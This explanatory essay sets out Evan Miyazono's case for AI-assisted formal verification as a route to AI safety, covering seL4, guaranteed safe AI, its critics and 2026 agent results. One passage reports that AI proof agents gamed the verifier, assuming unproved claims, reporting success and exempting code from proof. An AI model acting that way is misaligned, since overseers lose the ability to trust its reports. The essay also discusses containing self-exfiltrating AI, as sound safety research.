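# Evan Miyazono's case for AI-assisted formal verification as a path to AI safety

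## What does formal verification prove, and how did Evan Miyazono come to it?

Evan Miyazono founded the nonprofit Atlas Computing in October 2023 to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that people should write down precise rules for what an AI system may produce, and that the system should have to prove its output obeys them.

Miyazono's proposal relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Computer scientists have done this for decades, but rarely, because experts had to write most of the proofs by hand and a proof could be many times as long as the program. Miyazono is betting that AI can do this work cheaply enough to make proof an ordinary part of building software.

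### Program, specification and proof

*The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page paper for non-specialists from Atlas Computing, describes verified software as having three parts: the software, a specification that lists its goals and constraints, and a proof that the software meets the specification. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. It usually leaves open how the program does it.

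*Formal methods*, an introduction by Galois, a company that does formal verification commercially, gives a small example. A monitor in a nuclear reactor needs a function that takes a temperature, as a whole number, and returns "true" if it is below 2200. A tester would run the function on a few values inside the range, a few outside it and some at the boundary. A verifier instead writes a contract with two clauses: for every temperature below 2200 the result is true, and for every temperature of 2200 or more it is false. A tool then analyzes the code with the temperature left as an unknown, *t*. If *t* is below 2200, the comparison in the code is true, which satisfies the first clause. Otherwise it is false, which satisfies the second. Every whole number falls under one of the two clauses, so the function meets the contract for every possible input.

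If a program takes a single integer as input, a tester could match the certainty of the proof by trying every value, since a typical computer integer has only about four billion. Two such inputs have more than 18 quintillion combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. Most programs take far more input than that. Galois compares the proof to Pythagoras' theorem, which mathematicians proved for all right triangles without measuring each one.

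Long proofs can contain mistakes too, so verification engineers write theirs in a formal language and hand them to a proof checker. This is a small program, with no machine learning in it, that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Finding a proof can take years of ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Once the checker accepts a proof, it is as good as an expert's, even if it came from a careless student or an AI model that nobody understands. People still have to trust the checker, but it is small enough to inspect closely. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, an account of the verified operating-system core seL4, Klein and colleagues (2014) considered the logical correctness of their machine-checked proofs "a nonissue in practice". They worried more about unrealistic assumptions and about proving a property that does not mean what they thought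 it did.

### An empty list is always in order

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output is in order. In symbols, if the output is *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ whenever *i* < *j*. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

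To repair the specification, the programmer must add that the output contains the same items as the input, with each number occurring as often as it did there. If repeats weren't counted, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. Together, the two conditions completely determine the output, but they don't limit running time. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds an ordered one would also pass, and 20 different items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements.

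A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong. The empty list is an easy mistake to spot, but a realistic specification can run to thousands of lines. In lecture slides on seL4, Heiser (2013), one of its creators, reported that very shallow testing found 16 faults and verification found 460. Of those 460, about 160 were in the program code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. Attempting a proof exposes a specification error when the specification and the code disagree, but the proof can still succeed if both contain the same misunderstanding.

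A proof about the code cannot show that the specification matches what its writers intended. Checking that is a separate job called specification validation. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. People can still prove particular properties, and the seL4 team proved that its specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. But a gap like the one in the sorting example remains. None of the team's formal models represents time, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, so the confidentiality theorem rules out very little of what one program might learn about another from how long things take.

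### What verification achieved, and what it cost

Atlas's two-page paper supports its case with a handful of successes. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, its team finished proving that the kernel's code matches its specification. By Heiser's count, that took 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code. Further proofs have since taken the total well past a million lines. If the hardware works and the proof's other assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or read past the end of an array. seL4 now runs in national security systems and in electric cars made by NIO.

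CompCert, a compiler that translates C into instructions for a processor, took much less work: three person-years, and 42,000 lines for the compiler and proof combined. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) suggest two reasons in *The HACMS program*. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the original does, whereas a correct microkernel has no short definition. A compiler also works in separate passes, which can be proved correct separately. The proof does not rule out every bug in CompCert, however. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that randomized tests had found in C compilers, including a few in CompCert. Those few were in an unverified front end and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. In six years of processor time, the tests found no errors in CompCert's verified middle section of the kind Regehr's team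 had found in every other compiler.

Atlas's most dramatic example is HACMS, a program of the US military research agency DARPA that rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. DARPA hired professional attackers, a "red team", and gave them full documentation and source code. At first they could seize the quadcopter in flight. After engineers rewrote much of its software with formal methods, the attackers spent six weeks trying to break in wirelessly and failed. In the next round, each aircraft's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for verified, security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux with a camera application. The red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a quadcopter test flight, but after another six weeks they had neither escaped the partition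 nor disrupted either aircraft's flight.

Atlas's paper describes these attackers as having physical access to the aircraft, but Fisher and colleagues report that the program's threat model excluded physical access and assumed correct hardware. The closest case was a later demonstration in which a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software onto the helicopter, which still stayed inside its permitted zone. The result is impressive even without physical access. The program verified only some of the software and relied on the kernel to contain the rest, which is much less work than verifying everything on board.

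On cost, the paper reports that verified code in one project came to roughly twice the price of a comparable unverified system. Its footnote leads to a recorded talk, but the figure very probably goes back to the seL4 accounts that Klein and colleagues published. Those give the following effort, with the last column worked out from them:

| System | Person-years | Multiple of conventional estimate |
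|---|---|---|
| seL4 as built, with proofs and proof tools | 22.7 | 5.7 |
| The same, leaving out reusable tools | 13.7 | 3.4 |
| A second verified kernel (estimate) | 8 | 2 |
| Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel | about 6 | 1.5 |
| seL4 built conventionally (estimate) | 4 | 1 |

"Twice" therefore compares two estimates. The team expected a repeat to take 8 person-years, with the tools built and the method known. The 4 person-years come from SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code. Heiser later compared seL4 with a real system, Pistachio, in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post on the blog microkerneldude. He put Pistachio's cost at a half to a third of seL4's, not counting the investment in tools. A fair reading of this record is two to three and a half times, and Atlas used the low end. In the method's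 favor, seL4 cost $362 a line with everything included, while the industry's rule of thumb for conventional high-assurance software, without any proof, was about $1,000 a line.

These multiples don't apply to large programs. Heiser says verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work unless engineers can split it into independent pieces. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

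Fisher and colleagues add other obstacles. A 2006 survey put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Verified programs tended to run somewhat slower, because every optimization needs its own proof, and they reached the market later. Software companies rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs did, so it would be hard to persuade them to pay even a modest premium for correctness.

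Cryptography became the main exception. Its algorithms have short mathematical definitions, and a flaw in them can expose everyone who uses them. Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with French and American partners, set out to verify the software behind secure web connections. *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that the project's code now runs in the Firefox browser, the Linux kernel and the Python language. The project's largest library needed about 245,000 lines of source to produce 135,000 lines of verified code. That is fewer than two lines of source per verified line, compared with more than twenty for seL4. The team started with more than twenty researchers and engineers, but it never finished verifying its implementation of the handshake that opens a secure connection.

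### Miyazono's route to Atlas Computing

Miyazono had no part in these projects. He trained as a physicist. His 2017 doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Nanophotonic Resonators for Optical Quantum Memories based on Rare-Earth-Doped Materials*, describes microscopic optical cavities coupled to erbium ions, a step toward devices that store the quantum state of light.

He then joined Protocol Labs, the company behind the data-storage network Filecoin, where he mostly worked on how to fund and organize research. His website lists a program that gave $5 million in grants to academics working on networking, distributed systems and cryptography. For about five years he ran the company's arm for long-term research and metascience, the study of how science works. He also created Network Goods, an internal studio with up to 25 people and a budget of up to about $7 million a year. It started projects such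 as hypercerts, a scheme for funding public goods, and spun them out as separate organizations.

Miyazono also came to AI safety through the studio. It supported David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, while he wrote the first proposal for the Open Agency Architecture, a design in which AI systems must show that their plans satisfy formal specifications. Dalrymple took the idea to the British research agency ARIA, where it became the Safeguarded AI program. By Miyazono's account, Dalrymple and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch jointly suggested that he start what became Atlas.

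In its founding announcement, Atlas Computing reported nearly $1 million in funding, mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term survival. It had no office and a staff of two, with Miyazono as chief executive and Daniel Windham as software lead. Atlas meant to build prototypes and a community around Dalrymple's program, though it took no money from ARIA and Dalrymple was not an employee. While ARIA paid for the foundational research, Atlas would look for tools that people could use before that research was complete, and for users, funders and companies to take them up. This was much closer than foundational research to what Miyazono had been doing at Protocol Labs.

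## What would an AI have to prove under his proposal, and how far could such proofs reach?

Miyazono asks an AI system to prove that each piece of work it hands over, such as a program, meets its specification, but not that the system itself is safe or means well.

Atlas Computing laid out the procedure in its April 2024 announcement. A person, group or institution first writes a specification containing baseline safety requirements and any other requirements they choose. They then question the specification with tools that contain no machine learning, to find out what it allows. A separate AI system takes the specification and produces candidate solutions, each with evidence that it complies. Finally, software checks the evidence automatically. With today's general-purpose AI, people have to review each answer by hand, if they review it at all.

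*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that sets out the theory behind designs like this one, gives the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave as the old one did and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The AI writes the Rust code and a proof that it meets both requirements. If the AI has made a mistake or added a back door that changes what the program does, no valid proof exists for the checker to accept. But if the C program already had a back door, the AI must preserve it to meet the first requirement, and only the second might rule it out.

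Atlas presents all this as a complement to alignment, the effort to build human values into AI systems, and relates it to three existing lines of work. The first is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that trains a model on a written list of principles, with a language model judging how well answers comply. Atlas compares the people in this method to legislators whose laws are so nuanced that a language model has to act as executive and judiciary. Atlas proposes using a non-learned checker for an objective baseline of rules, and says this could count as a variation or subset of Constitutional AI. It could also count as scalable oversight, the second line of work, which seeks ways to supervise AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. The third is evaluations, which measure how safe a model's outputs are. Atlas expresses hope that researchers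 in this field will help express goals as states of a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect the world.

Compared with Constitutional AI, the design has the advantage that nobody can talk a proof checker into a lenient reading, but the checker can enforce only the rules that someone has managed to formalize. "Nobody logs in without the right credentials" is a promising candidate, unlike "Never give harmful advice." Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the second rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

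Miyazono therefore meant to start with limited domains. In a February 2024 email to supporters, he argued that AI can have quantitative safety guarantees there, as other kinds of engineering do (Miyazono, 2024, *Atlas Computing updates*). If Atlas could show that products with such guarantees were easy and rewarding to build, researchers might put more effort into defensive capabilities. People could then fill in the gaps between domains, "rather than aiming for alignment in one fell swoop".

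Filling the gaps looks much harder than the first step. Verifying an email server and a laboratory robot separately does not guarantee that an AI agent using both is safe, because neither specification covers what the agent might do with the two together. The usual technique is to break a safety requirement for the whole system into requirements for its components and prove those one by one. But some AI components have no formal specification to prove anything against, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. In a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision, but they may have no way to define correct recognition of a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues point to research on software that infers the missing contracts between components.

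### Guaranteed safe AI

In the position paper, Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a family of designs with three parts "guaranteed safe AI". A safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts what effects the AI's actions will have. A verifier then provides a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can check the AI system itself or only its output, in which case the AI can remain a black box. Atlas's design checks only the output.

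The world model is what separates this from ordinary software verification. Without one, a verifier can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. That is enough for a sorting function, but the users of a household robot care about what happens after the robot moves its arm. The paper's own examples show how quickly the demands on the model grow:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
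| Translating C into Rust | Same behavior, and none of the listed security flaws | Permitted inputs, and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | A ranked set of rules, with a smaller core for unfamiliar situations | The car, other road users, the weather, and people's preferences |
| Diagnosing disease | A precise diagnosis, its causes, and effective treatment | The human body, and outside factors that contribute to disease |

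The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many possibilities. Human behavior is the obvious difficulty. The authors doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviors, with no claim about which is likely, and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them.

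This is logically sound, but it can make a system too cautious to be useful. A car that has to allow for every pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment may be able to satisfy its specification only by driving very slowly. To make the car useful, the engineers have to assume that pedestrians won't do certain things, and any of those assumptions could turn out to be false.

The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranking for world models starts with having no model, then moves up through black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have fully audited. Above those come models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications run from level 0, where there isn't one, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Atlas's baseline rules would sit at about level 3,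 which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. The verifier has eleven levels, starting with no guarantee and ad hoc testing, and the paper describes only the top three as giving strong guarantees.

### What a guarantee is worth if the model may be wrong

The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and a short calculation shows how much depends on that. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has probability at most ε when the model is right, and that the model is wrong with probability at most δ. In the worst case, every error in the model leads to harm. Then

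P(harm) ≤ P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(model wrong) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the total risk is at most 1.0001%, and nearly all of that comes from δ, the doubt about the model. A stronger proof that lowered ε to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%, while halving δ would lower it to about 0.5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related bound for a system that acts over time. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most δ, and the proof covers *n* steps, then the system satisfies its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a δ of one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000, though the system may do far better.

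δ is also hard to estimate. An engineer might measure how often the world model errs on typical plans, but an AI that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the check does not pick a typical plan. If a few plans pass only because the model is wrong about them, the search may well find those. The position paper raises this problem for specifications, as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but the same reasoning applies to world models.

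### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that the best available guarantees will cover only rough approximations of their behavior over short periods. Structural engineers already model the forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances, but guaranteed safe AI is supposed to go far beyond that. No drone in use today comes with a proof that it cannot crash. Even the HACMS proofs covered only software and did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air.

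The position paper, which Nora Ammann co-wrote, anticipates this objection and gives three replies. The first is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This is correct, but much of Dickson's point still stands, because a guarantee that the chance of a catastrophe is "at most 1%" is of little use.

The paper's second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans in the world, and if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every way the plan could cause harm before it begins. An AI could therefore predict the world well enough to be dangerous even if nobody, including the AI, had a model good enough to certify its plans as safe.

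The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage over testing, which often leaves unstated the main assumption that deployment will resemble the test. The authors also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for explicit models but weaker evidence for proofs, since the engineers made bridges safer using the tolerances and approximations that Dickson has in mind.

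The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof closes the gap between specification and implementation. Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model to close the gap between specification and reality, which moves much of the original difficulty into that model.

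Biology is the hardest test of how far such proofs could reach. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro consider terrorists who use advanced AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack, in part by requiring proof that biochemical designs are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this kind of requirement amounts to demanding "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a proof would also have to account for quantum chemistry.

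The position paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, has the much more modest goal of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs hardly any biology, because it only has to show that the machine checks every order against the list and refuses matches. Writing the list does take biology, and a dangerous sequence missing from it will pass. On the general difficulty of writing specifications, the paper argues that most other approaches to AI safety need them too, and that better AI will help by proposing and criticizing them.

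These objections do little to weaken the first stage of Miyazono's plan. For most software, the "world" is a processor, a set of permitted inputs and an attacker with stated powers, and engineers can describe those fairly well, though not perfectly. The position paper notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Still, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to produce verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety or that developers could build it instead of generally capable AI and stay competitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It recommends formal verification for code that AI writes and for the software that contains AI, but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

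Verified software can still reduce the danger from AI indirectly. Atlas argues that it would favor defenders in cybersecurity, and *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that an unusually well-protected power grid might make it harder for a model to take over after copying itself out of its developer's control. The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds apply much more strongly to the second stage of Miyazono's plan, in which guarantees spread from software to everything else.

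### A competition to forecast toxicity

In its announcement, Atlas proposed to try one physical domain early, through a competition in forecasting toxicity. The model was CASP, in which research teams predict protein shapes before the organizers reveal the experimental results. Atlas wanted to show that people can build a useful, objective specification language for a physical system, and thought that a list of bioactivity parameters, measures of what a substance does to living things, could serve as one. A laboratory could then ask an AI for a molecule that does a certain job and has a predicted toxicity below stated limits.

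Biochemistry is a sensible place to try this, since chemists can test a forecast by experiment. But the competition would produce a track record rather than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. Software could prove that a molecule's *predicted* toxicity is below the limit, but it would take experiments to find out how often such predictions are wrong, which is the δ of the earlier calculation. The competition would be useful mainly for measuring that error rate, though the rate might not hold for the unfamiliar molecules an AI would design. A molecule could also cause harm that none of the listed parameters measure.

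Miyazono drafted a proposal, addressed to Convergent Research, for a focused research organization. Convergent Research sets up these organizations, which are time-limited nonprofit teams that each build one piece of scientific infrastructure. In February 2024 the proposal was "pretty much on the back burner" for another month or two, though finding money and a leader for the competition was among Atlas's top goals for that year.

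### Safeguarded AI turns to cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program first focused on the physical world. When Atlas was announced, the program had £59 million to spend over four years, and Dalrymple planned to use systems such as the British electricity grid to answer basic questions about specifications, models and verification. In 2026 the program issued a call for software work that applies AI-enabled formal methods to cybersecurity. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), by a researcher funded through the call, describes the call's premise in terms close to Miyazono's: AI is good at the kind of search that made formal methods slow, and "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The call asks teams to build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their key properties.

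This puts the program closer to the work where proofs are advancing fastest. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The researcher's own project, Keystone, is a collaboration with Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland that aims to verify the software that runs large language models for their users. Such a model is in principle a mathematical function from a text to probabilities for what comes next, but the servers use many shortcuts to compute it quickly. They split the model's working memory into small blocks, reuse earlier results when two requests begin with the same text, and add new requests to a batch that is already running. A mistake in any of these could corrupt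 an answer or mix up two users' data. The Keystone team wants to prove that the fast version still computes the original function, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* calls a challenging but well-defined task. The proof would not show whether the function is a good one, so a model that gives dangerous advice would give the same advice on a verified server.

Proofs about the surrounding software could, however, limit what such a model can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked experts to rate research tasks, including provable measures to stop an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's systems. They ranked these measures among the ten most important priorities, with a score of 35.2 on a scale from −10 to 100. Methods for auditing AI companies and their systems scored about the same, at 36.8. On cost-effectiveness, though, auditing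 scored 1.74 and the provable measures 0.03, presumably because the experts expected the provable measures to take far more effort. The expert groups were small, and the organizers recruited partly through their own professional networks, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sixtyfold difference.

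## Can AI make verified software cheap enough to favor defenders?

Miyazono expects verified software to pay off first in cybersecurity, where he thinks AI will otherwise help attackers more than defenders. The two-page paper from Atlas Computing and the organization's home page, *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, together make an argument with five premises:

1. AI lowers the skill that an attack requires, so more people can carry one out.
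2. Patches take time to deploy. If AI can write a patch and an exploit for the same flaw at the same moment, attackers can use the exploit until the patch arrives.
3. An AI that finds flaws so that another AI can fix them is a powerful weapon in the wrong hands.
4. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone having found them.
5. AI can make proofs cheap enough for wide use.

Atlas concludes that verification could spread within years and shift the balance strongly toward defense.

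Jason Gross, who ran experiments on AI and verification for Atlas, illustrates the fourth premise with an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code inside the browser could make it print, so the proof also shows that no such attack exists. But the proof has to cover nearly the whole browser, even though the theorem is only about printing.

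To make proofs like this practical, Atlas's paper asks for four kinds of tool:

- tools that generate specifications from natural language
- tools that help people understand, compare and improve specifications, and find their edge cases
- tools that write programs from specifications with little or no human input
- tools that prove, or give other objective evidence, that the programs meet the specifications

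In a February 2025 talk, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono argued that AI could soon make up for the shortage of verification specialists, and that this was urgent because AI-generated code was spreading fast. Most progress since then has been on the last two kinds of tool.

### From Gross's experiments to a translated textbook

Atlas says only that Gross's experiments suggested the AI of the time was good enough for meaningful progress. In the interview, Gross said that after experimenting with OpenAI models such as o1, he judged frontier models "basically good enough" to write program proofs that are long and tedious but need no deep idea. He saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems. There was little training data in proof languages, and a proof that is almost right is useless. Proofs also tend to be 10 to 100 times as long as the program, so verifying Linux might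 take billions of lines. Gross wasn't too worried about the length, since the lines could be produced with computing power instead of by engineers with doctorates.

He was more concerned about proof checkers, which can slow down dramatically as programs grow. One proof in his doctoral work would have taken more than 4 million years. He estimated that at most two performance engineers had ever worked on Rocq, a proof language about 40 years old. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a newer proof language, describe a related difficulty in such systems, where turning code and specifications into statements to be proved "has not scaled so far."

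Gross left Atlas to found a company, Theorem, with Rajashree Agrawal. Its main published result is *lf-lean*, from February 2026, in which AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. For each statement, a program first generated the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. The AI wrote a Lean version, another tool converted that back into Rocq, and the AI then had to prove the result equivalent to the original. The models managed 97% of the statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked the rest. People spent about 15 hours solving those six, and the models then finished the job. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times as much human work.

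That figure compares a real project with an estimate. Translation is also an unusually favorable task, because Theorem could define "correct" once and apply the definition to every statement. Choosing that definition still took care. Under the usual mathematical definition of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would pass as a translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem therefore required the statements to match in structure. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (2026), Gross acknowledges that this strict test pushes the AI toward copying the original's structure instead of writing natural Lean. The proofs took about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of source, or 36 to one, compared with about 24 to one for seL4's human-written proofs.

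### What AI agents verified in 2026

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), an engineer at the German security company secunet, describes a project closer to a product. AI agents wrote and verified nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including cryptography and a client for secure web connections. One cryptographic component took about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time 20- to 40-fold, with the lower figure including review and preparation, and calls the comparison illustrative.

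Most of these proofs show only that the program will not hit a run-time error, such as reading past the end of an array. They are still valuable, since memory-safety bugs account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay Miyazono gave feedback on. But they do not show that the program does its job. In one case, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving an encryption key. The code passed every proof, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the same protocol.

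The agents also cheated. When an agent could not prove a claim, it told the verification tool to assume the claim was true and reported success. Philipp banned this, and an agent then marked pieces of code as exempt from proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a stricter setup that protects the specifications from the agents and documents every remaining assumption. Agents in that setup built verified checkers for the output of automated solvers, and one checker was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent.

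Two further results compare well with earlier work. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents built a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, in more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. It can connect to OpenSSL, a standard implementation. Project Everest, an earlier human effort, never finished verifying its TLS handshake, though the comparison is fair only if the new theorems are as strong as the ones Everest set out to prove. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher describes using Claude to produce a 7,800-line compiler proof in about 96 hours. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months.

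Benchmarks show more clearly where agents fail. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole code repositories, containing 2,705 specifications, instead of single functions. The best agent wrote and fully verified 27 of the 43 repositories, but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up the shared intermediate results they needed.

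*RAIN* (2026), a proof-writing agent, proved over 90% of the theorems tested from a recent repository. Vero's 63% is a stricter measure, because it counts a repository only if the agent proves everything in it. Vero's repositories average 63 specifications each, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of proving each specification would complete a repository about 0.1% of the time. It would need a success rate of about 99.3% per specification to complete 63% of repositories.

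Researchers are also working on the shortage of training data that Gross described. For *ATLAS*, an Amazon and Cambridge project unrelated to Atlas Computing, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) generated about 2,700 verified Dafny programs and trained a small model on them. The model's scores on two benchmarks rose by about 25 and 50 percentage points. But the pipeline's specifications were often too weak, and repeated attempts to fix errors weakened them further.

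### Large programs and existing code

Most of these agents worked on new code or on code already prepared for verification. HighVoltage, a project by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., is a better test of Atlas's claim about infrastructure. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the two teams will try to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that open connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for private networks. Galois is using Rocq with mature tools, while Math, Inc. is using Lean with newer ones. The policy institute RAND is funding the work, which should produce either a proof or a detailed account of what went wrong. Neither team appears to have published results yet.

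Linux as a whole has about 40 million lines. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the square rule that Heiser gave for specifications to the length of the code, starting from about 20 person-years for the 10,000 lines of seL4. If AI makes the work *s* times faster, then a program of *n* lines takes

20 × (*n* / 10,000)² / *s* person-years.

Even with Theorem's 350-fold speed-up, Linux would take more than 900,000 person-years.

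This is too pessimistic if engineers can divide a program into parts and verify them separately. Theorem's models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine linked statements at once, but did well when they could build on results already proved. The 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem worked on with Claude also suggest that much useful code comes in manageable pieces. The essay's forecast of a 3 to 10 times speed-up over the next few years now looks low. AI has clearly made proofs much cheaper for well-specified components, but nobody has yet shown the same for a large existing system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* adds that the savings depend on access to the best models and enough money to run them, which many open-source maintainers lack.

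### The Riemann hypothesis had a short specification

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to a timeline from Lean. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, about 85 times the length of seL4's original proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

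That result makes it hard to argue that program proofs are too long or intricate for AI. But the Riemann hypothesis fits in one sentence: every zero of the zeta function whose real part lies between 0 and 1 has a real part of ½. Mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since 1859, so they can check that the Lean statement matches it and leave the 17 million lines to the proof checker.

A web browser has no comparably short definition of what it should do, because its developers, users and advertisers want different things from it, and many of their requirements have never been written down. In *Beyond Code* (2026), a report on a workshop of computing researchers, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues expect the bottleneck in software to move from writing code to specifying it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reaches the same conclusion from experience building verified tools. A formal-proof expert writing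 for the software consultancy Tweag (2026) found AI's proofs very promising after a small experiment, but doubted that writing a tight specification and having AI fill in the code is an efficient way to program. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most where a short, agreed definition already exists, as it does for a cipher or a translation.

### Does AI favor attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute has strong evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A real attack would probably be harder, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra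 access at the start. Still, the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

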